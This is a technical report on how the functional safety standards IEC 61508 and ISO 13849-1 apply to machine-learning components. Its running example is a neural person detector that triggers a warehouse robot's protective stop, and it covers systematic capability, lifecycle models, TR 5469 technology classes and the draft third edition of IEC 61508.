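# Applying the systematic capability requirements of IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 to machine-learning pipelines

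## What the two standards require of software, and how a learned detector is made

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on an active control system working correctly. A light curtain that cuts a press's power when a hand crosses it is an example, because it protects people only while its sensor, electronics and software all work. A fixed fence around the press protects people without a control system, so it is outside functional safety. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. ISO 13849 serves the same purpose for the control systems of machinery.

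The software rules in both standards are written for a programmer who turns a written specification into code. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples, and an optimisation procedure fits the numbers that determine what the software does. A *learned component* is software whose behaviour comes mainly from such fitted numbers. A *machine-learning pipeline* is the series of steps that produces it, from collecting data to converting the finished model for its target computer.

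The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The third edition is due in early 2027, according to *What is IEC 61508?*, a page by the 61508 Association, an industry body that supports users of the standard. The first part of ISO 13849, which contains the design rules, reached its fourth edition in April 2023.

### Hazards, safety functions and a warehouse robot

IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance on functional safety and AI systems but sets no requirements, adopts these definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the full text of TR 5469. The report also repeats the order in which designers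 should reduce risk: first make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the user. Safety functions are part of the second step.

The running example from here on is a robot described in an annex of TR 5469, an autonomous platform that carries materials around an industrial warehouse. Its software has two domains, isolated from each other. The application domain receives tasks over a wireless link and handles localisation, mapping and navigation. The safety domain provides the emergency stop, the protective stop, speed limitation and muting (the temporary automatic suspension of a safety function). Only the protective stop uses machine learning. Cameras around the robot feed images to a neural network, which estimates the distance to each point of the scene. Conventional software then builds a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation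 and sends a stop signal to the motor if it finds one.

The running example differs from the annex in that its network detects people instead of estimating depth, which makes questions about data and labels easier to picture. Its protective stop also has a required performance level of PL d, whereas the annex sets no required level.

Performance levels (PL) run from a to e, and a risk assessment determines which one is required. The guidance in ISO 13849-1 uses three judgements: how serious the injury could be, how often people are in the danger zone, and whether they can get out of the way. A loaded platform can pin someone against a rack, and people work in its aisles throughout the shift, but it moves slowly enough that an alert worker can usually step aside. Serious injury, frequent exposure and possible avoidance together give PL d.

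IEC 61508 has its own scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that have to act often, each level on both scales corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, so a designer can convert between them.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
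| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

SIL 4 has no counterpart in machinery. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, the protective stop of one robot running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. A fleet of a hundred robots would have slightly less than one such failure a year.

### Random and systematic failure

For hardware, those bands are close to something a team can simply measure. A relay's contacts weld together after some number of operations. Nobody can tell when a particular relay will fail, but a large batch fails at a steady rate. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), a talk by a functional safety consultant, describes random hardware failures as occurring at predictable rates but unpredictable times. Engineers can therefore add up component failure rates and compare the sum with the band.

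Software has no equivalent of the welding contact, because running a program for ten years does not change its instructions. If the robot's program reacts too late when two people approach at once, it had that defect when it shipped and will react too late whenever the same situation recurs. This is a *systematic failure*, one that follows deterministically from a cause and that people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. All software failures are systematic, and hardware can fail this way too, for instance when a designer picks an undersized brake.

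IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification for machine control systems, makes the same distinction between random failures, which occur only in hardware, and systematic failures, which can occur in hardware or software. A note to its definition of failure goes further and excludes items consisting of software alone, because failure means losing an ability that the item had. On that reading, failure applies to the system that runs a program, while defects in the program itself are faults.

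This creates a difficulty for a standard built on failure rates. *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* (Johnson) defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system performs its functions satisfactorily, under all stated conditions, within a stated period. Yet the introduction to the software part of the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), states that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified". By convention, a team that has met all the requirements of the standard may therefore claim that its safety function achieves the target failure measure. Assessors judge how rigorously the code was developed instead of measuring its failure rate, and the required rigour rises with the SIL.

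The same introduction bases the requirements on judgement and practical experience from industry, so the convention is only as good as that experience, which comes from software that people wrote by hand. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, describes a robust body of knowledge on avoiding systematic failures in conventional software. It adds that functions built with machine learning depend less on a specification and more on data, so the catalogue of measures needs extending. A team that applied the 2010 procedure unchanged to a neural network would draw the same conclusion without the experience that supports it for conventional software.

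### Systematic capability and the three routes to it

A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from sensor to brake. Manufacturers, however, sell parts, and a buyer has to know whether a part is good enough for a SIL 2 function. IEC 61508 calls such a part an *element*. Clause 3.5.9 of Part 4 defines an element's *systematic capability* as a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of the confidence that the element's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of a given SIL. That confidence applies to one specified element safety function, and only when the buyer uses the element as its safety manual instructs.

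Reeve illustrates this with a temperature transmitter rated SC 2. Its element safety function is to measure temperatures from 0 to 100 °C, to within 2 °C, and report the result as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. The rating means that this function meets the systematic requirements of SIL 2 when people install, use and maintain the transmitter according to the manual. It does not cover temperatures outside that range, such as a furnace at 400 °C. A person detector would need a similarly specific statement of its safety function, because "detects people" is far too vague.

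A SIL 2 function needs elements of systematic capability 2 (SC 2), or a combination that reaches it. Two independent elements in parallel can reach one level above the weaker of them, so two SC 1 elements can support an SC 2 claim. Adding more elements does not increase the gain. The designer must justify the claim of independence by analysing causes that could disable both elements together. Two networks trained on the same photographs would have trouble passing that analysis, because the same kinds of scene would be missing from their training data. Besides systematic capability, the designer must show that the hardware architecture suits the SIL and that the calculated rate of random failures falls within the SIL's band. The weakest of the three results limits the claim.

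IEC 61508 offers three routes to a systematic capability.

*Route 1S* is compliant development. The team follows the standard's lifecycle from specification to validation, applies the prescribed techniques and measures, and documents both. Most work on learned components concerns this route because it applies to new designs.

*Route 2S* is proof in use. The manufacturer or user shows from operating records that the element has performed the same function reliably under the same or sufficiently similar conditions. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021), the standards allow a familiar component that nobody has assessed against them only on the basis of such a history. The end user keeps overall responsibility even if a supplier does the assessment. A neural network's records quickly become outdated, because retraining produces a new element with no history, and a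 warehouse with different lighting may no longer count as a similar condition.

*Route 3S* covers existing software that its makers did not develop to the standard. The team assesses it against requirements in clause 7.4.2 of Part 3. On the robot, this route could matter for the software around the network, such as an open-source library that performs the arithmetic.

### The V-model and the tables of techniques

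Route 1S organises software work as a V. Bömer, Büllesbach and colleagues (2021) at the IFA, the occupational safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explain the model for machinery in *Practicable implementation of the requirements concerning safety-related embedded software*. On the descending branch, each design step produces a written specification for the next. On the ascending branch, each test checks the software against the specification at the same level of the descending branch.

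For the robot, the work would start from a safety requirements specification, which requires the platform to stop before it touches a person. The software specification defines what the program must do to meet this requirement, such as issue a stop signal within a set time once a person is closer than a set distance. The system design divides the task into modules, perhaps one each to read the cameras, detect people, compare distances and drive the output. A module design specification then describes each module in enough detail for a programmer to code it. After coding, the team tests each module against its design, tests the assembled software on the target hardware against the system design, and finally checks the whole against the safety requirements.

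The model distinguishes verification from validation. *Verification* checks that the output of one phase meets the requirements set for that phase. *Validation* shows that the finished system meets its safety requirements. Both are routine for the module that compares distances. But the module that detects people would need a module design specification that explains how a pattern of pixels amounts to a person. Nobody knows how to write one, which is why machine learning is used.

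Every step produces documents, which are most of what an assessor examines. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for developers and assessors, lists the evidence clause by clause. Requirements must be clear, precise, unambiguous and testable. Each needs a unique identifier and a link to the system requirement it comes from, which is known as *traceability*. The validation plan must state the input signals with their sequences and values, the expected outputs, and the pass/fail criteria. Configuration management must cover the specifications, the source code, the test plans and results, and every tool that creates or tests the software. A learned component adds items that are not on the guide's list, including the training images, the labels and the fitted parameters.

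The standard then prescribes how to carry out each step. Annex A of IEC 61508-3 has ten tables, covering the steps from the requirements specification to the functional safety assessment, and Annex B has nine more that give further detail. Each row lists a technique and its grade for each of SIL 1, 2, 3 and 4. HR stands for highly recommended, R for recommended, a dash for no recommendation either way, and NR for positively not recommended. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission and agree it with the assessor.

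Part 2, which covers complete systems, has tables of the same kind, and Reeve reprints one on system validation. Functional testing is highly recommended at every level. Statistical testing has a dash at SIL 1 and 2 and is recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Field experience is recommended up to SIL 3 but not recommended at SIL 4. Part 2 also grades how effectively a technique must be applied, from low to high.

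For software, the informative Annex C of Part 3 grades rigour on a three-step scale, which The 61508 Association uses throughout its guide:

- R1 means no objective acceptance criteria, or limited ones. Black-box testing based on judgement is an example.
- R2 means objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as tests with a coverage metric.
- R3 means systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof.

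SIL 1 and 2 call for R1, SIL 3 for R2 where available, and SIL 4 for the highest rigour available. The robot is at about SIL 2, so it needs only R1, the least demanding level. The level of rigour determines how thoroughly a team applies a technique, so a lower level does not help a machine-learning team when its pipeline contains nothing to which the technique can be applied.

The committee draft of the next edition's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the V-model and the graded tables. It moves the traceability requirements into a new table for activities that span the whole lifecycle, and it clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element achieves.

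### The software clause of ISO 13849-1

Machine builders more often start from ISO 13849-1. Its 2023 edition, *Safety of machinery*, puts the software requirements in a new Clause 7 and adds an Annex N with measures for avoiding faults in software design. Two distinctions determine which requirements apply.

Software is classified by who supplies it and by the type of programming language used. *Embedded software*, usually firmware, comes inside a finished subsystem, and its maker does not intend anyone to modify it. The designer of a machine's control system writes *application software* for that particular machine, including the logic, limits and calculations that link inputs to outputs. A *limited variability language* lets the user combine ready-made functions, as in the block diagrams of a safety controller. A *full variability language*, such as C++, can express almost any program.

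*Funktionale Sicherheit* (Schulz-Basten, 2023), a presentation for the German accident insurers, describes one table of measures in Annex N for application software in a limited variability language, and a second for embedded software and for application software in a full variability language. Phoenix Contact, a maker of automation equipment, reports a simplified V-model for application software and validation that depends on the performance level. The program that runs a neural network on the robot uses a full variability language, so the second table applies whether the robot's builder writes the program or buys it inside a camera.

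Bömer and colleagues set out how the requirements for embedded software rise with the performance level in the 2015 edition.

| Required level | What applies to embedded software |
|---|---|
| a, b | Seven basic measures, including a lifecycle with verification and validation, documented design, modular and structured coding, functional testing, and suitable activities after changes |
| c, d | The basic measures and nine more, including a structured specification, configuration management, tools with confidence from use, code walk-through with control flow analysis, extended testing, and impact analysis after changes |
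| e | Clause 7 of IEC 61508-3 at SIL 3, with an exception for diverse two-channel designs |

ISO 13849-1 thus defers to IEC 61508-3 at PL e, except for two-channel architectures of category 3 or 4 whose channels differ in specification, design and coding, where the measures for PL d suffice. DGUV's *Safety of machine controls to EN ISO 13849*, a page by the umbrella body of those insurers, describes the 2023 changes to the software requirements as further clarification. The 2015 scheme is therefore a fair guide to the grading, but a project aiming at PL e should use the 2023 text to determine when IEC 61508-3 applies.

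At PL d the robot is just below that point, so its builder could work from ISO 13849-1 alone, but that standard's short lists offer little help with a learned component. TR 5469 has an annex that interprets the tables of IEC 61508-3 for AI line by line, and no equivalent for ISO 13849-1. A builder who wants published guidance therefore has to use the IEC tables.

Neural networks fit the older rules for module design awkwardly. Bömer and colleagues recommend as few paths through a module as possible, simple relationships between inputs and outputs, and no branches that depend on complicated calculations. A typical network easily meets the first recommendation because it has almost no branches. It conflicts with the third because its output goes into a single comparison that determines whether to stop or carry on, and that output comes from a calculation with millions of terms.

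### How a neural person detector is made

For the robot, the team first drives platforms with cameras through warehouses and records images of people walking, crouching, carrying boxes and half hidden behind pallets, in daylight and under failing lamps. The team also needs many images without people, so that the network can learn when the robot should keep moving. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives an example of a data set specification for a road vehicle. The specification covers the amount and type of data, the conditions the data spans and how it is divided into parts.

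Annotators then *label* the images, usually by drawing a box around each person. Annotators disagree, so labelling needs a policy that settles, for example, whether a hand sticking out from behind a shelf counts as a person. The road-vehicle example has two independent annotators for every image and a third for a random tenth of the images.

The team divides the labelled images into three sets. It uses the *training set* to fit the network and the *validation set* to compare versions of the network during development. It keeps the *test set* aside until the end, to estimate performance on images that were not used in development. Despite its name, the validation set is not used for validation in the functional safety sense.

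A neural network is a mathematical function f(x; θ). The input x is an image, and the output is a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image indicates a person there. The *weights* θ are numbers, often tens of millions of them, that determine what the function does once people have chosen its form. They start at random values or at values from an earlier network.

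Training adjusts the weights. For each image xᵢ with label yᵢ, a loss function ℓ measures how far the output is from the label, and the average over N images is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

The training program computes in which direction a small change of the weights would lower L and takes a short step that way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here ∇L is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of images, and the program repeats the step hundreds of thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure refers to the protective stop. The procedure lowers the average loss, and unless the team weights the loss differently, missing a person in a rare posture counts no more than slightly misplacing the box around a person in a common one.

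The program periodically saves the current weights as a *checkpoint*. A team usually trains several networks, with different learning rates, architectures or random starting values, and ends up with dozens or hundreds of checkpoints. The team compares them on the validation set, selects one, and sets a threshold for the score. Raising the threshold makes the robot less likely to stop for objects such as coat racks, but more likely to miss people.

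To run the selected network on the robot, engineers export it from a training framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow to an exchange format such as ONNX, and a graph compiler such as TensorRT turns it into a program for the robot's processor. The compiler often merges operations and replaces 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones to save time and memory. The network on the robot is therefore not numerically identical to the one the team selected, and a score just above the threshold before conversion can fall just below it afterwards. IEC 61508-3 has requirements for tools that can introduce errors in this way.

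The weights stay fixed after conversion, since TR 5469 allows only offline learning, during development, for a network in the robot's role. The same image then gives the same output every time, apart from small differences in rounding. If the detector misses a worker in dark overalls in front of dark racking, it will miss the same image tomorrow, and only a change to the data, the weights or the design will fix it. IEC 61508 defines this as a systematic failure, even if a miss rate of, say, 0.1 per cent on the test set resembles the failure rate of a relay. Unlike the relay's rate, which reflects wear in its contacts, the detector's rate depends on the mix of images in the test set, and it changes when the robot moves to a darker warehouse.

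## Deciding whether the standards admit a learned component

A missed person counts as a systematic failure, so the team has to control the detector's misses through the software rules of IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. Before paying for data collection and training, the team needs to know whether those rules allow a neural network in a protective stop. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 mentions artificial intelligence in only one row of its recommended techniques, and safety engineers disagree about what that row covers.

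### The row on artificial intelligence in Table A.2

Table A.2 lists techniques for software architecture design, in which a team divides the software into parts and decides how those parts will cope with faults. The fifth row, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has a dash at SIL 1 and NR (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The next row, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grades. It covers software that rearranges itself while running, for example to work around a failed part.

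The robot's protective stop is at about SIL 2, the lowest level with an NR ("not recommended"). NR is weaker than a ban, because a team may use such a technique if it documents its reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees. But few suppliers want to begin an assessment that way, and anyone who reads only the words "artificial intelligence" and the grade will conclude that the standard bans the network. Kindermann (2025) heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, he expects that anyone who had to defend AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk. He can also imagine a time when a company has to explain, after an accident, why it left out AI that would have prevented it.

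In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification body TÜV Rheinland, argue that the row covers only AI that reacts to faults in the control system. They cite the description of the technique in Part 7 of the standard, which mentions AI that supports fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervisory actions. On their reading, the objection to such AI is that its reactions make the system unpredictable, and the row does not apply to a network that detects people, because that is part of the control system's ordinary work.

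The wording of IEC 61508 supports the view that its restriction on AI fault correction does not cover a learned component that performs the safety function. The description in Part 7 assumes that the AI's rules come directly from the specification and that engineers can check them against it, as they can with the hand-written rules of an expert system. Millions of fitted weights do not meet that assumption. The tables also grade methods for making software dependable, whereas detecting people is this software's function. A cautious assessor could still reply that a committee unwilling to let AI repair a fault at SIL 2 would hardly have let it perform the whole safety function. The committee probably never considered this case, since the 2010 edition came out before deep networks became the usual way to find objects in images.

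### Whether training can satisfy the rest of the standard

The other requirements of IEC 61508-3 apply even if the row does not. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, read the row as one sign that the standards discourage machine learning in general, but their main argument does not depend on it. Conventional software does what its designers specified, so careful design and checking give good reason to trust its behaviour. A trained network instead generalises from a finite set of examples, so its output can be wrong even when the team has followed every step correctly. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that this kind of development cannot directly meet the requirements of the functional safety standards.

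They believe that the current standards rule out three things in particular:

- safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour
- a design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements
- repeated learning, which they treat as a form of dynamic reconfiguration

The first two of these affect the robot, but the last does not, because the detector's weights stay fixed after conversion. Nobody can guarantee that the detector will find every person, so a realistic requirement for it has to include a number, such as a maximum miss rate.

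Morikawa and Matsubara also compare the development of a learned component with the V-model. Engineers cannot state the component's preconditions, inputs and outputs clearly enough to derive a complete set of tests. They cannot trace a wrong output to a particular weight. They also cannot confine the effects of retraining to one part of the network, so they have to revalidate the whole system each time. Reviewing and testing the network's internal parts is impractical, and the training phase has no standard process.

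Braband and Schäbe accept that a learned component will sometimes be wrong. They begin with the hazard analysis, which treats the control system as a black box, so the robot needs PL d whatever is inside its detector. They would then count the network's errors as random failures and reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for them.

Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by a single measured number. Applied to the robot, it would report a person when the number is above a threshold z. If the numbers for scenes with a person follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the classifier misses a person with probability

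β = Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the team reserves half of the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for the network, and one person an hour steps into the robot's path. Then β can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, and m has to lie about 4.9 standard deviations above the threshold.

That result depends almost entirely on assuming a normal distribution, because a test set of ordinary size contains practically no examples that far into the tail. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic for a similar reason, since it assumes that the true model is known. Nobody knows the true model for camera images of a warehouse. The proposal also conflicts with the terms of IEC 61508, under which the network's misses are systematic. An assessor would have to accept a kind of failure that the standard does not recognise in software.

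According to Braband and Schäbe, replacing the analysis of the model with operating records would require at least three million failure-free hours for SIL 1, or about 340 years for a single robot. They consider such totals hard to reach in practice.

Morikawa and Matsubara, for all their doubts, do not tell developers to give up. They describe five ways round the problem:

- a conventional monitor that supervises the learned component
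- three or more differently designed networks
- an assessed learning process
- a measured rate of dangerous failures
- proof in use

The measured rate is close to what Braband and Schäbe propose. Only the monitor fits the existing rules without a new interpretation. If the monitor is sufficiently independent of the network and itself meets the full required level, the network no longer counts as safety-related. The robot would still need a conventional protective stop.

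### Usage levels and technology classes

Each of the two papers gives one answer for all AI on whether the standards admit it. TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) instead classifies AI by what it does in or around the safety system (its usage level) and by how far existing methods can deal with the technology (its technology class). The report offers this scheme as an example, so a project may use another.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse robot |
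|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make automated decisions | The person detector that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make automated decisions | A diagnostic that reports a dirty lens to maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A coding assistant used to write the stop function |
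| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | The same assistant used to write the lens diagnostic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that changes how often the stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation | A learned program that predicts tomorrow's orders |

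The robot examples are illustrations, but the one at level C follows a case in TR 5469, in which an AI technique raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. A learned planner that sends the platform through crowded aisles makes the protective stop act more often, however well the navigation software is separated from the safety software. The planner is easy to misclassify as level D because the navigation software runs in an isolated domain.

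The usage level also determines when the software may learn. At levels A1 to C, ISO/IEC allow learning only during development. Learning in operation is possible only at level D.

The class describes the technology:

- *Class I*: developers can build and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- *Class II*: existing standards do not fully cover it, but developers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
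- *Class III*: existing standards do not cover it, and no known methods can make up the difference.

Existing standards apply to class I technology at every usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, the team has to assemble appropriate requirements from existing risk reduction concepts and from the report's own chapters on properties, verification, control measures and processes. Class III has no accepted solution at those levels. At level D, existing standards suffice for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function.

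The line between class II and class III depends on whether adequate methods exist, and ISO/IEC note that the effectiveness of such methods varies with the application and the usage level. A team therefore cannot determine the class from the architecture alone. A convolutional network that detects standing adults in a bright, empty hall might belong to class II, while the same architecture in a cluttered, badly lit warehouse might not. The team can propose class II at the start, but can confirm it only after the methods have proved adequate.

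### The robot's detector, element by element

The parts of a neural network on a robot can belong to different classes. ISO/IEC put the C++ libraries that a network runs on in class I because developers can review them systematically against IEC 61508-3. They say existing concepts can also handle the software that translates a model into executable code. They consider deep learning models more likely to be class II or III.

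| Element | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inference library | I | Ordinary code for known arithmetic, with a specification that reviewers can check |
| Graph compiler and machine-code compiler | I | Tools that perform a defined translation |
| Network code (the program that arranges the layers and passes data between them) | I | Engineers wrote it, and can test whether it carries out the intended calculation |
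| Weights | II at best | They determine what the detector recognises, and no specification explains their values |

The table is less reassuring than its three class I entries suggest, because even a library with no faults will give wrong results if the weights are wrong. The compiler's rounding may also meet its own specification and still cause a missed detection, so the team has to check the converted network.

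The classification of the protective stop as a whole depends on the weights. The detector is at usage level A1, and it is in class II if the team can find adequate methods. The classification still saves work, because the team can apply IEC 61508-3 as it stands to the library, the compilers and the network code, and spend its additional effort on the weights and the data behind them.

### What the machinery standards leave out

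The robot's builder may never use IEC 61508, because machine builders usually work from ISO 13849-1 or from IEC 62061, which applies the SIL scale to machine control systems. ISO/IEC found in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it, without naming them. ISO/IEC also list both machinery standards among the sources developers can use to identify the properties that a safety system needs.

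ISO 13849-1's measures for embedded software at PL d apply whether a programmer or an optimiser produced the behaviour. The disputed row in Table A.2 of IEC 61508-3 becomes relevant only at PL e, where most designs fall under that standard. A builder at PL d therefore does not have to resolve that dispute, but still has to explain how to carry out the required code walk-through on the weights.

IEC 62061 is no more helpful. IEC (2021) lists a new structure, an extension to non-electrical technologies and a functional safety plan among the main changes in the current edition. It also says that the document is "not intended to limit or inhibit technological advancement". This is a reason not to read silence on learned components as a prohibition, but it does not provide a method to follow. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2026), published in March, is five pages long, too short to cover learned software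 fully.

ISO/TR 22100-5 deals with the implications of embedded machine learning for machinery and relates it to ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machines. It does not cover safety systems that use AI, including safety-related sensors such as the robot's detector.

### What Edition 3 changes

The third edition of IEC 61508 addresses learned components in its scope, using the classes of TR 5469. In February 2025 IEC circulated a draft of Part 4 (definitions) with new entries for "software technology classes". The drafts of Part 1 (general requirements) and Part 3 (software) state which classes the standard covers, but do so differently.

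| | Draft of Part 1 | Draft of Part 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Covered | Covered |
| Class II | Covered in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Named, without a condition |
| Class III | Absent from the statement of coverage | Named together with class II |
| Role of TS 22440 | Source of additional requirements | Source of further details |

TS 22440 is a technical specification on functional safety and AI that ISO and IEC are still writing. The Part 1 draft mentions class III only in a note, which allows the SIL concept for the hardware that runs class III software. A processor could therefore have a SIL 2 rating while the network running on it remained outside the standard.

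The corresponding sentence in IEC's draft of Part 3 is garbled. It says that the document applies to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb. It could mean that Part 3 covers all three classes, or it could be what remains of a sentence that excluded classes II and III. Covering class III fully would make little sense, since by definition no adequate methods exist for it. Part 3 is also meant to be used only with Parts 1 and 2, so the condition in Part 1 would presumably apply to class II in any case.

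The cross-references also suggest that the committee had not yet aligned the parts. For the class definitions, Part 1 refers to clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while Part 3 refers to clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. According to Part 4's contents list, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of verifying the output of software tools, not a class.

A more serious question is whether TS 22440 is compulsory. A standard's normative references clause lists the other documents whose content counts as part of its requirements. In IEC's draft of Part 1, that clause lists Parts 2 to 4 and two guides, but not TS 22440. A developer who claims conformity must show that all relevant requirements have been met, and assessors could disagree about whether these include TS 22440. One could hold that the scope makes it compulsory for class II, and another that a document missing from the normative references cannot be compulsory.

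These are drafts, and the final text may differ. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1, 3 and 7 closed on 13 November. National committees can only accept or reject the drafts at this stage, so the wording is settled. In mid-November, IEC's catalogue listed neither a result nor a publication date. Its entries carry the year 2026, but The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

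In its summary of the final Part 1, IEC confirms that the scope uses technology classes to clarify the position of AI. The accompanying new requirements concern human factors and security. For AI, there are only references to external guidance, so developers should not expect a chapter on how to build a safe network.

The equivalent summary for Part 3 lists ten changes, including new rules for software tools, and AI is not among them. IEC does mention separate guidance on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, that term refers to conventional programs that engineers adapt to a site through configuration data, such as the track layout in a railway signalling system, rather than to machine learning. Neither the Part 3 list nor IEC's summary of changes to Part 7 mentions the AI row of Table A.2 or its description. A team moving to Edition 3 should check the published text for the row before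 assuming that the new scope has settled the argument about it.

### The progress of TS 22440

*Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the original proposal for TS 22440 as published by the British standards body BSI, justifies the project on the grounds that general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, which makes it hard for industry to adopt the technology. According to a later BSI proposal, a joint group writes the specification, with members from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, so some of the people who write the document also refer to it.

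The work started as a single document. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* records that this project ended on 6 May 2024, when the committees registered three separate parts.

| Part | Content | Last recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| TS 22440-1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024, and still at that stage in January 2025 |
| TS 22440-2 | Guidance | Registered in May 2024, and still at that stage in January 2025 |
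| TS 22440-3 | Examples of application | Vote on the committee draft closed in April 2026 |

Part 1 matters most for a claim of conformity because it will contain the requirements. A committee draft, such as ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, must pass at least one more vote before publication.

All three parts cover the same three situations, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* sets out:

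- AI within a safety function
- a conventional safety function that protects people from a system using AI
- AI as a tool for designing, developing or verifying safety functions

The robot's detector belongs to the first. DIN, the German standards body, also states that the Part 1 requirements are for use with the applicable functional safety standards. IEC 61508 therefore depends on TS 22440 for class II, and TS 22440 depends on a standard such as IEC 61508 for everything else.

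People close to the work are cautious. In the abstract of a conference talk on the joint group, the functional safety company exida acknowledges that the work has taken longer than expected. It adds that the proposed methods may be unsuitable and that crucial ones may still be undiscovered. If that proved true for person detection, the robot's weights would belong to class III, and publishing the standard would not change that. Kindermann reported in October 2025 that the group was about to meet in Sydney. He said it was working to bring requirements management, configuration management and solid proof that the concept is valid to developers who tend to feed in data and are satisfied when the system behaves well.

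### If Edition 3 appears first

On these dates, Edition 3 will probably come out before TS 22440. If the final Part 1 keeps the condition in the draft, IEC 61508 will then cover class II software only in combination with requirements that are still unpublished. Until then, a developer could not show that the weights conform to the combined requirements, however good the evidence. This does not affect the library, the compilers or the network code, because class I needs no second document.

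Some teams will fill the gap with TR 5469, which is already available and covers many of the same topics. It contains no requirements, so following it can support an argument but cannot establish conformity. Others may obtain the committee drafts of TS 22440 through their national standards body and accept that clauses may change during the project. Staying with the 2010 edition avoids the classes, but means the row in Table A.2 applies again. Edition 3 cancels and replaces the 2010 edition, so this choice will also become harder to defend over time, except where a contract or another standard cites the 2010 text by date.

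The robot's builder has somewhat more freedom. A project working to ISO 13849-1 at PL d does not depend on the scope of IEC 61508, and the missing specification does not formally block it. The assessor will still want to know which methods justify trust in the weights, and will probably use TR 5469 as a benchmark. EU machinery law also imposes conditions.

A builder who needs a certified product before TS 22440 appears can change the architecture. A safety-rated laser scanner with conventional software would perform the protective stop at PL d, and the camera network would only slow the robot early when it detects someone. This moves the network from usage level A1 to level C, as long as the safety case does not rely on the slowing. The drawback is that the safety function can no longer use the network to recognise people whom simpler sensors miss. For example, a scanner that measures distance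 in one horizontal plane will not detect a worker leaning into the aisle above that plane.

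## Choosing a lifecycle that covers machine learning

Before collecting any images, the robot's builder needs a safety plan that lists the project's phases, the documents due at the end of each one and the people who will check them. The V-model supplies all of this for the module that compares distances, but for the detector it supplies only the initial requirement and the later tests. It doesn't cover the steps in between, such as when to collect images, who approves the labels, or whether the trained network or its converted copy counts as the finished module.

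Several groups have proposed lifecycles that add machine-learning steps to the middle of the V-model. All of them keep part of the original model, and they differ mainly in how much they leave the developer to work out. No standard requires a machine builder to use any of them, so the builder can choose, provided the assessor agrees.

### Matching IEC 61508 to an AI lifecycle

ISO/IEC 5338 is an international standard that describes the life of an AI system as a set of processes. Annex D of TR 5469 matches those processes to 26 phases of IEC 61508, from the first concept to decommissioning. These rows matter most for the detector:

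| Phase in IEC 61508 | Processes in ISO/IEC 5338 |
|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | Risk management |
| Software safety requirements specification | Stakeholder needs and requirements definition; system analysis |
| Software design and development | Knowledge acquisition; AI data engineering; implementation |
| Validation plan for software | Verification; validation |
| Integration of hardware and software | Integration |
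| System safety validation | Validation; continuous validation |
| Overall modification and retrofit | Maintenance |

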